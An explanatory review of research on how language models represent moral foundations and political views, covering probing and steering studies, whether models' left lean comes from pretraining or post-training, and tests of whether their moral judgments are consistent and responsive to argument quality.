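But the alignment is modest. One measure is the probability that a random post about a foundation scores higher than a random comparison post, where 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.66 in the best base model, and the median for loyalty was 0.56. Even these figures come from the best-performing layer for each model and foundation, chosen from the layers where the posts came out in the expected order. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a third of the layers reversed that order.

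The sparse features were more specific. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. GPT-5.1 labelled the features and people checked the labels, but some are still doubtful. For example, one feature listed under authority responds to polite, expert-sounding answers, including advice about clutter, but an authoritative tone is different from a belief that people should respect authority.

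In the steering test, the researchers pushed the activations along each foundation's direction by up to 20% of their usual size and had the models rate statements from a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose steadily with a positive push and fell with a negative one. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test dropped by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested, so the pushes left their general knowledge largely intact.

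The published slopes imply fairly small changes. The largest push would raise the score by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and by 0.5 in Mistral 7B Instruct. In the base versions, it would raise the score by less than 0.1.

The count of 68 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers tried every layer and, among those where the score moved the right way and roughly in a straight line, picked the one with the steepest effect. A small push along nearly any direction changes a score roughly in a straight line, and a random direction would move it the right way in about half the layers. Many random directions could therefore pass the same test at some layer. Comparing the size of the effect with that of random pushes would give better evidence that a direction is specific to care or authority.

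### How the moral directions relate to one another

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions point the same way:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The directions $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ both have length 5, and their dot product is $3\times4+4\times3=24$, so their cosine is $24/25=0.96$. If the second direction is $(4,-3)$ instead, the dot product and cosine are both 0, so the directions are at right angles. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02.

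*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies this measure to three base models from the OLMo family. It uses six probes, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. Each probe used 40 pairs of sentences, with each pair matching a moral sentence to a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. In the main model, OLMo-2 1B, every probe was at least 87.5% accurate at every layer. But each was tested on only 16 sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The probes also worked at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words, so they may depend heavily on vocabulary.

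At a middle layer, the six directions had an average cosine of 0.26. A simple way to interpret this is to suppose that each direction combines a part $s$ that all six share with a part $u_i$ of its own:

$$v_i=\sqrt{c}\,s+\sqrt{1-c}\,u_i.$$

If $s$ and all the $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine between any two of the directions is $c$. An average cosine of 0.26 then means that about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared. The model therefore has more than one detector for moral content, but its representations of the foundations are related.

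For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, so the method does not by itself make probes share a direction. A better comparison would use six related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of sport, because care and fairness are more closely related than tense and sentiment are. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the part the moral probes share could represent emotional charge instead of morality.

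The directions also depend on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated them in the 7-billion-weight model from a published set of moral scenes, using only five per foundation. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within the original data were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method. Much of this mismatch is probably noise from using so few scenes, but it's a reason not to treat any one vector as the model's concept of authority.

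Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and purity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, but the test could not have given a statistically significant result. Six concepts can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the theory's division fitted best, the $p$-value would be 0.10. The $p$-values for the main model were between 0.40 and 0.80. The published cosines for one middle layer were also nearly the same on average within the theory's groups (0.265) as between them (0.260).

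*Tracing Moral Foundations* didn't find these groups either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of its 14 models, and loyalty and authority were close together in all of them. The researchers suggest this is because pretraining and post-training both reward compliance. Post-training can't be the main cause, because fairness was also closer to authority in six of the seven base models. The researchers note that the relations between foundations vary across human cultures too, so the results don't refute the theory.

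### Does early structure mean early opinions?

Reblitz-Richardson also tested 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining. The table gives averages over the six probes.

| Training step | Probe accuracy | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 36,000 | about 0.97 | 0.29 |

Most of the structure appeared within the first 5,000 steps, after which the directions slowly moved apart. Since these checkpoints were saved before any post-training, ordinary pretraining text must be enough to teach a model to distinguish moral concerns. But a model can distinguish harm from unfairness without having an opinion on assisted dying, since the same directions for care and liberty would be useful for continuing an essay on either side.

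To find out when the opinion itself forms, researchers would need to train a probe for the stance at each checkpoint and compare its output with the model's answers. The concepts may come from pretraining, but the steering results suggest that post-training could change how strongly they affect an answer. Post-training made the Llama and Mistral models more responsive to steering along the moral directions, while the Qwen base models were about two to four times as responsive as their post-trained versions. Base models are worse at following questionnaires, though, which could explain some of the difference in Llama and Mistral.

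Another study makes post-training look more important. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) tested 14 Llama and Qwen models on data from 272 Taiwanese students. The models were given each student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had to predict the student's answers to six others. The questionnaires covered traits such as empathy, personality and loneliness, but not moral or political views. Larger models reproduced the correlations between traits but exaggerated them. In Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, the correlations were about one and a half times as strong as in the students.

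The researchers then derived a direction for each of 16 traits and compared the cosines between these directions with the correlations between the students' traits. The two sets of values correlated at 0.66 in Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, but at no more than 0.14 in any base model. The base version of that Qwen model still exaggerated the human correlations by 28%, so it could produce the behaviour without the internal pattern that this method detects.

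Hsu and colleagues distinguish three findings: that a probe can read information from a model, that the directions for different traits are arranged as the traits are in people, and that steering changes the model's answers. Probes could read the information in both base models they tested, but the directions lacked the human arrangement. They obtained the directions by having models answer as people with high or low scores on a trait, which may put base models at a disadvantage. The study therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that moral concepts appear in pretraining, but it does mean that the stage of training at which a structure seems to appear can depend on the method.

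### Directions for political views

Political positions also correspond to directions in a model's activations. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found that samples labelled left, centre and right fell in roughly that order along one main direction in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for both globalization and the economy. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier probing work that found approximately linear directions for political perspective.

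A single left-right direction in a model's activations may be too crude, since a model can be liberal on abortion and conservative on policing. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore describes learning a separate direction for each political dimension from the differences between a model's activations for paired left and right statements. If paired statements also differ in vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", the direction may reflect the words as well as the opinion.

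Moral and political directions could help test whether a model's politics depends on its moral concerns. *Tracing Moral Foundations* tried this by pushing models from authority towards care and asking them to rate their own politics from very liberal to very conservative. Psychological research on people predicts a shift towards the liberal end, but only 4 of the 14 models moved that way. Another 6 moved towards the conservative end, and 4 hardly moved. The same push matched predictions more often on a questionnaire about personal values, where 64 of 84 changes went in the predicted direction.

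These results don't support the paper's broader claim that steering shifts political ideology as theory predicts. But a single self-rating is a poor measure, especially for models whose training may make them less likely to name a political side. Repeating the experiment with policy questions would be more informative. If steering a model towards care changed its answers about suffering but not its position on welfare or assisted dying, those positions would probably depend on something else.

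### Representing a view is different from endorsing it

A model has to represent views that it doesn't express as its own. To summarize a bishop's case against assisted dying, it must process arguments about the sanctity of life, whatever opinion it would give if asked. A probe that detects opposition to assisted dying while the model writes the summary may be detecting the bishop's view. The left-to-right ordering of political samples in a model's activations has the same ambiguity, because a model can recognize a conservative text without giving conservative answers.

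The foundation directions have even less to do with endorsement. The direction for care separates scenes of unkindness, such as the one with the laughing girl, from breaches of convention, so researchers can use it to identify what kind of scene the model is processing. Steering along this direction may raise the model's ratings on care by making suffering more prominent, much as mentioning a patient's pain in the prompt could.

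Reblitz-Richardson studied 300 dilemmas in which two moral foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, and trained a probe on the model's activations for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. On average, a pair's own two foundations explained about 12% of the direction its probe found, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs. The two foundations contributed about equally, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as a sign that the model represents the conflict before reaching a judgment.

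But these probes learned to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, using labels that contained no verdicts, and nobody had asked the model to choose. Such a probe would probably detect the subject of the dilemma whether or not the model leaned towards one side. Detecting a verdict requires a different probe, trained on dilemmas the model resolves in different ways.

Researchers could distinguish the views a model endorses from those it only represents by giving it the same argument in three settings. The model would report a bishop's opinion, play the bishop, and answer as itself. If a direction in its activations represents the model's own stance, that direction should predict its answers in the third setting, even when the prompt describes someone who disagrees. Steering along that direction should change the model's own answer but not its report of the bishop's opinion. If both changed,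 steering would probably have altered how the model processed the topic in general.

A direction that passed these tests would show that the model holds the view only if the model's stance also stayed the same across wordings, languages and users.

### Can the answer be read before the reasoning begins?

If a model's moral stance can be read from its activations before it writes any reasoning, the stance may depend little on that reasoning. The studies of moral foundations can't test this, because they recorded activations while models were reading text or about to rate a statement. *Tracing Moral Foundations* leaves the effect of written reasoning to future work.

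In a direct test, researchers would collect the model's eventual verdicts on many questions. They would train one probe to predict the verdict from activations at the end of the prompt, and others to predict it from activations at later points in the trace. They would then measure how well each probe predicted the verdict on questions it wasn't trained on.

There is a limit to how accurate the first probe can be. If the prompt stays the same, so do the activations at its end, apart from tiny numerical differences, whichever trace the model goes on to write. The probe therefore has to make the same prediction every time. If the model supports assisted dying with probability $p$, the best possible accuracy on that question is

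$$\max(p,\,1-p).$$

This is 95% for a model that says yes 95% of the time, but only 60% for one that says yes 60% of the time. If a probe at the end of the trace reaches 100% in the second case, the other 40 points depend on what happened while the model was writing.

High probe accuracy before the model starts reasoning is harder to interpret, because an answer can be predictable before the model has worked it out. A probe could predict that the product of two even numbers will be even before the model has multiplied them. It could also predict support for assisted dying because the prompt describes a competent patient and the model reliably reasons from competence to permission. A classifier that sees only the words of the question is a useful control. If it predicts the verdict as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model had already settled on an answer.

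Researchers could also steer the early activations towards opposition, once while letting the model write a new reasoning trace and once while forcing it to keep its original trace. If the verdict changed both times, the early activations would have an effect that doesn't depend on the written reasons. If it changed only when the model wrote a new trace, the activations would affect the verdict through those reasons.

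Evidence of an early, independent effect would not prove that the model had absorbed its verdict directly from training data, since it might apply a principle as it reads the prompt. Researchers could test for this by finding a representation of the patient's competence in earlier layers and changing it while leaving the prompt alone. If the stance then moved as it does when the prompt describes a confused patient, the model would be using the patient's competence, which a principle of autonomy makes relevant. As with other tests for a principle, the cases should be unfamiliar.

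## Would better reasoning lead models to the same opinions?

All six models that Opper questioned voted for assisted dying, and *POW* (2025) cites David Rozado's 2024 finding that 23 of 24 models scored left of centre on political tests. If models from rival companies had worked out the same answer independently, their agreement would be some evidence for it. Suppose each of six models has a 70% chance of choosing the better-supported side of a yes-or-no question. If they are independent and all agree, the odds in favour of their answer rise from even to $(0.7/0.3)^6$, or about 161 to 1. If all six are repeating what they learned from one source, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one model's answer, and the odds are about 2.3 to 1.

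### Why models from different developers agree

One explanation for the agreement is that different model families train on public corpora that lean in much the same directions. If so, models should agree most on questions where English web text clearly favors one side.

Developers also have similar aims in post-training. If these aims lead models to agree, the agreement should appear or grow during post-training even when the pretraining data differ. A company with different aims should also get a model with different opinions. xAI's Grok gives more conservative answers on some issues, which fits this explanation, though its training data may differ too.

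The third possibility is that models converge because they reason well, as mathematicians with different teachers accept the same proof. If so, agreement should rise when models think before answering, including among models that started from different views. There is little sign of this so far. In Madur's experiment, thinking barely changed the overall agreement between five models. People with higher P scores also tend to be more liberal, but if the P score partly measures politics, as Emler objects, that link doesn't show that the models' liberal lean is a sign of maturity.

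### The argument that a left lean is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the shared aims of post-training are enough to explain the lean. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Base models don't necessarily have a political lean, and the lean seems to enter in post-training.
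3. A harmless model avoids injury, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central progressive concerns. Developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives value more.
4. An honest model follows the evidence and expert consensus, which people on the far right reject more often, for example on climate change and vaccines.
5. A model trained to be harmless and honest must therefore lean left.

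Hagendorff adds that researchers who treat this liberal lean as a defect are arguing against the aims of the training. But his premises don't show that models "must" lean this way. He describes the values in developers' guidelines as strongly correlated with liberal ones, and a correlation supports only a tendency.

**Harm and fairness.** In the surveys by Graham and colleagues, conservatives drew on care and fairness as well as the other three foundations. The premise is more plausible if it means that a model trained only on care and fairness has the narrower set of concerns typical of liberals. Yuan and colleagues' experiment offers some support, because prompts endorsing either care or fairness moved models to the left, though the models may have been imitating the people who usually hold the endorsed value.

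People who agree that harm matters can still disagree about whose harm counts. Supporters of assisted dying point to patients in unbearable pain, while opponents point to those whose relatives might pressure them into it. Fairness, too, can mean equal shares or rewards in proportion to work. If training for harmlessness favours one side of these disputes, someone has probably already decided which harms matter most. The political side associated with a value can also change. Hagendorff lists free speech among the values that conservatives favour, but support for free speech raised the civil-liberties score on the human rights inventory used in Minnesota, and the liberal church had the higher average score.

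Barmettler found that models looked progressive on a Swiss questionnaire and centrist on actual referendums. But *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports a left lean on concrete policies too. When chat models wrote policy recommendations for the United States, GPT-4o mini classified most of the viewpoints in them as left-leaning. Models have more freedom when choosing which policies to recommend than when voting on a fixed proposal, which may explain part of the difference.

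When models don't have to recommend anything, the lean can disappear. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model often wrote as a partisan, but not always for the same side. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and it called Medicare for All a disaster. On the political openings, the post-trained version described the subject neutrally or gave arguments on both sides. Tam suggests that earlier studies found a left lean because their tests forced models to agree or disagree. This explains why the models took sides, but not why they so often took the same side. Still, the post-trained Llama was trained to be helpful and harmless and gave balanced answers, which is a counterexample to the claim that the lean must appear everywhere.

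The lean probably appears before post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* also reports mostly left-leaning recommendations from base models, though the skew was generally milder than after post-training. Pretraining data can supply a lean, and post-training seems to strengthen it.

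Developers can also change the aims of training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training for even-handedness directly, by labelling example answers with their editorial slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers predict that a model trained this way will give more balanced answers when its prompt is labelled "UNBIASED". Hagendorff thinks neutrality is neither feasible nor desirable, because in his view it implies indifference to harm. But a developer could have a model present both sides on assisted dying and still correct false claims about vaccines.

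### Does training for truth move a model left?

Hagendorff's premise about honesty relies partly on an experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, from Pythia base models of three sizes. They trained each size on each of four sets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. They then used these reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

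Hagendorff thinks this probably happens because liberal positions agree with scientific consensus. If so, the lean should be greatest on scientific questions. But in the published regression, the truth-trained models leaned left about three and a half times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, although no scientific consensus settles whether unions are good. On taxes and the death penalty, the models scored right-leaning statements higher than left-leaning ones.

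It is also unclear whether truth caused the left lean. Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, and these leaned left too. The lean could have come from pretraining, or from the test statements, which GPT-3.5 wrote. The researchers checked whether stylistic differences between true and false statements could explain their results. They found this likely for one dataset but not for the others, and they left the cause open.

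*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) adds to the doubt. It reports that fine-tuning changed models' political scores, but that the political content of the fine-tuning data made no difference. Fine-tuning might therefore shift a model's answers regardless of the data's political content. The two studies used different kinds of model and different tests, so this doesn't refute the 2024 finding. A direct check would be to train a second set of reward models on the same statements with the true and false labels swapped. If those models also leaned left, a preference for truth couldn't be the cause of the lean.

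### Checking for one-sided errors in economics

Contested moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, but many depend partly on facts that researchers have studied. If a model's mistakes about those facts favor one political side more often than the other, its moral reasoning starts from skewed premises.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models for such mistakes. It used 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each stating whether one thing raised, lowered or did not clearly affect another in a particular setting. Four language models, without seeing the results, predicted what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. For instance, a supporter of intervention might expect a higher minimum wage not to reduce employment, while a supporter of free markets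 might expect less hiring. The two sides' predicted expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched one side in 878 of these, the interventionist side in 507 and the free-market side in 371.

The models were right 70.3% of the time when the result matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it matched the free-market one. Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate on the interventionist results, while Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on the free-market results. The overall gap hardly changed when the researchers compared questions of similar rated difficulty. It was 20.2 percentage points in healthcare and 1.0 in trade.

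But an accuracy gap can arise without any ideology. Suppose a model has no information about the individual studies, but has learned that 57.7% of the results match the interventionist expectation, and predicts an interventionist result 57.7% of the time. It will be right on 57.7% of the interventionist results and 42.3% of the free-market ones, a gap of 15.4 points. That gap is larger than the one in the real models, whose predictions favoured the interventionist side 59.5% of the time.

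Lee and colleagues also report a measure that avoids this problem:

$$B = 100\times\frac{E_I - E_M}{E},$$

where $E_I$ and $E_M$ are the numbers of wrong answers that match the interventionist and free-market expectations, and $E$ is the total number of errors. The guessing model would make about 214 errors in each direction, so its $B$ would be 0. The real averages were +2.3 for closed models and +7.3 for open ones. The errors do lean towards intervention, but much less than the accuracy gap suggests.

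This measure also changes what the study implies about training. The researchers compared two Qwen 3 base models with their post-trained versions and concluded that the bias may begin in pretraining, because both base models already had an accuracy gap of about 10 points. But the base models' $B$ was close to zero (−2.0 and +1.9) and rose to +9.6 and +16.9 after post-training. These figures support Hagendorff's claim that models acquire the lean in post-training, but not his claim that honesty causes it, because an honest model would have no reason to make more mistakes in one direction.

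Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model on these questions, at about 83% on both kinds of result, which fits the idea that better reasoning removes a lean. But it may also have remembered more of the papers, and the researchers say they can't separate memory from reasoning. Published results are also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since journals may favour some questions and findings over others. Two models that agreed on every economic effect could still disagree about policy, for example over whether higher wages justify some lost jobs.

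### Do models' opinions follow the arguments?

People often judge evidence by whether it supports what they want to believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments from 2013 to 2016 on ten models. In one of the original experiments, participants read about an energy law. Those who knew they would have to justify their party affiliation afterwards followed their party's position more closely than a control group did. The others varied things like the strength of the arguments or how polarized the parties seemed.

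The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Their average opinions across conditions were at best moderately related to people's, and several models refused so often that the researchers had to leave them out of some comparisons. This doesn't show that models reason impartially, because a reminder of party loyalty may not affect a model that belongs to no party, even if the model has a strong lean.

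In two of the experiments, participants also rated the arguments for and against each policy. Pate and colleagues checked whether support was higher in conditions where participants rated the supporting arguments as stronger than the opposing ones. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of conditions. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that ratings and opinions rank in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. In the experiment on tax cuts and education, $\tau$ was 0.904 for people, or about 95% of pairs. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.66 for the models, or 60% to 83%. The models' opinions therefore followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did.

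But a close match between ratings of arguments and opinions can also come from poor reasoning, such as when a person rates an argument as strong because she already likes its conclusion.

### Can a model rank its values?

Researchers can also check whether a model's moral judgments are consistent with one another. If a model chooses by weighing values, its choices should be transitive, meaning that if it judges $x$ worse than $y$ and $y$ worse than $z$, it should judge $x$ worse than $z$.

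Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate this with three military targets that differ only in their side effects. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die (a violation of care), striking B would damage an ally's tanks (loyalty), and striking C would destroy a religious site (sanctity). Suppose a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If $u$ measures how wrong each strike is, this requires

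$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),$$

which is impossible. The model can give a respectable reason for each choice, but it can't be choosing by how wrong each strike is.

Models answer with probabilities, so the researchers also needed less strict tests. A model might hold several rankings and use a different one each time. If it used the orders ABC, BCA and CAB (worst first) equally often, it would judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each two-thirds of the time. Its majority verdicts would form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent.

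The experiment tested five models on all 21 pairs of seven moral principles. For each pair, the model read a one-sentence description of a violation of each principle and chose the worse violation. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the violations in either order, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 sets, the majority verdicts fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only 8 sets fitted one when every pair had to favour the same ranking with a probability of at least 0.9, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings.

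These results are better than they may sound, because a model that chose at random in each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking with probability $7!/2^{21}$, or about 0.2%. But some of the consistency may not come from values. If the researchers built all the pairs from one fixed list, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the pairs would reverse that ranking. Something similar happened with Grok at one severity level, where physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad when the order changed. Across models and severity levels, reversing the order changed the ranking or its inconsistencies in 26 of 30 cases.

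When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. They call this an artifact of averaging, because the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok didn't match those models' rankings in any single set. That may be too harsh, since averaging over both orders is also a sensible way to cancel a preference for the first option. However, human raters had judged the examples of physical harm more severe than the examples of disloyalty at every level, so the models may agree on which examples are worse without sharing a ranking of values.

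All five models answered with reasoning switched off, so the study doesn't show whether thinking would make their choices more consistent.

### Coherence as a way to find a model's judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used coherence to draw moral judgments out of four base models. The method needs no human labels. It starts with a few random labels of "true" or "false" for moral claims, then repeatedly proposes changes and mostly keeps those that improve the score

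$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - \text{penalty for contradictions},$$

where $y_i$ is the label for claim $x_i$. The score is high when the model can predict each label from the others.

On everyday moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels matched those of crowd workers at least 81% of the time for all four models. On one set of commonsense cases, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86%. On questions about which situation is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%.

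Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. Their results are good evidence that models know common moral judgments before any post-training. But a model that had absorbed those judgments from its training text would score just as well on the benchmarks. The cases are also mostly uncontroversial. One of the two benchmarks discarded ambiguous items, so success on it is little evidence of how a model would handle a contested question like assisted dying.

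A model can inherit a coherent view from its training data. A church or a political party can teach a consistent set of positions, and a model trained on its writings could learn them all without evaluating any of them. Two models trained on different groups' writings could be equally coherent and disagree about nearly everything. Coherence therefore doesn't show that a model arrived at its principles by reasoning, although incoherence is evidence that it isn't applying one fixed set of principles.

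### Sensitivity to good arguments

Better evidence would be that good arguments change a model's opinion more than bad ones do. Researchers could give a model a strong and a weak argument on each side of a question, in separate conversations, and measure the change $\Delta$ in its probability of support. For arguments in favour, its sensitivity is

$$S_{\text{for}} = \Delta_{\text{strong}} - \Delta_{\text{weak}},$$

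and for arguments against, it is the same difference with the sign reversed. Suppose a strong argument for assisted dying raises the probability by 0.20 and a weak one raises it by 0.05, so $S_{\text{for}}$ is 0.15. A model that gives way by 0.20 to any argument scores 0, and so does one that never moves. A model that responds to quality only when it likes the conclusion would score well on one side and near 0 on the other, which is what motivated reasoning looks like.

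It is hard to decide which arguments are strong without assuming an answer. Researchers could use flaws that both sides recognize, such as a false statistic, an irrelevant premise or a conclusion that doesn't follow. They should also match the arguments for length and style, and leave out explicit conclusions.

A model could have learned in training to respond to the quality of reasons, but its opinions would still depend on reasoning in that better reasons would change them. To test for convergence, researchers could train copies of one model towards opposing views, then give them all the same strong and weak arguments. If the strong arguments brought the copies' views closer together and the weak ones didn't, reasoning would be producing the agreement. The copies might also keep disagreeing, since good reasoning from different premises can lead to different conclusions.

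### Judging reasons instead of verdicts

If competent reasoners can disagree, a reasoner's verdict is a poor measure of its competence. Kilov and colleagues draw a comparison with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. They therefore asked members of the public to compare pairs of moral analyses on the five criteria described earlier, such as identifying the relevant features of a case.

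In the first experiment, which used 12 cases from published research, all six models did at least as well as the best answers from a group of ordinary people. The second experiment used 12 new cases, written without morally loaded wording and with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones. Three of the models did worse than ordinary people at finding the relevant features in these cases. By the study's statistical model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers would beat ordinary people's in about 41% of comparisons. The new cases were unfamiliar and more cluttered, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop. Difficulty with either would be a problem for a model that has to notice what matters in a real situation.

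Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any criterion. Perhaps they reason no better about everyday cases, or perhaps the public can't recognize expert moral reasoning. Raters may also prefer reasons that support their own opinions, in which case their ratings would partly reflect whether they agree with the conclusion. Researchers could check this by having people on both sides of an issue rate the same analyses, including good and bad arguments for each conclusion.
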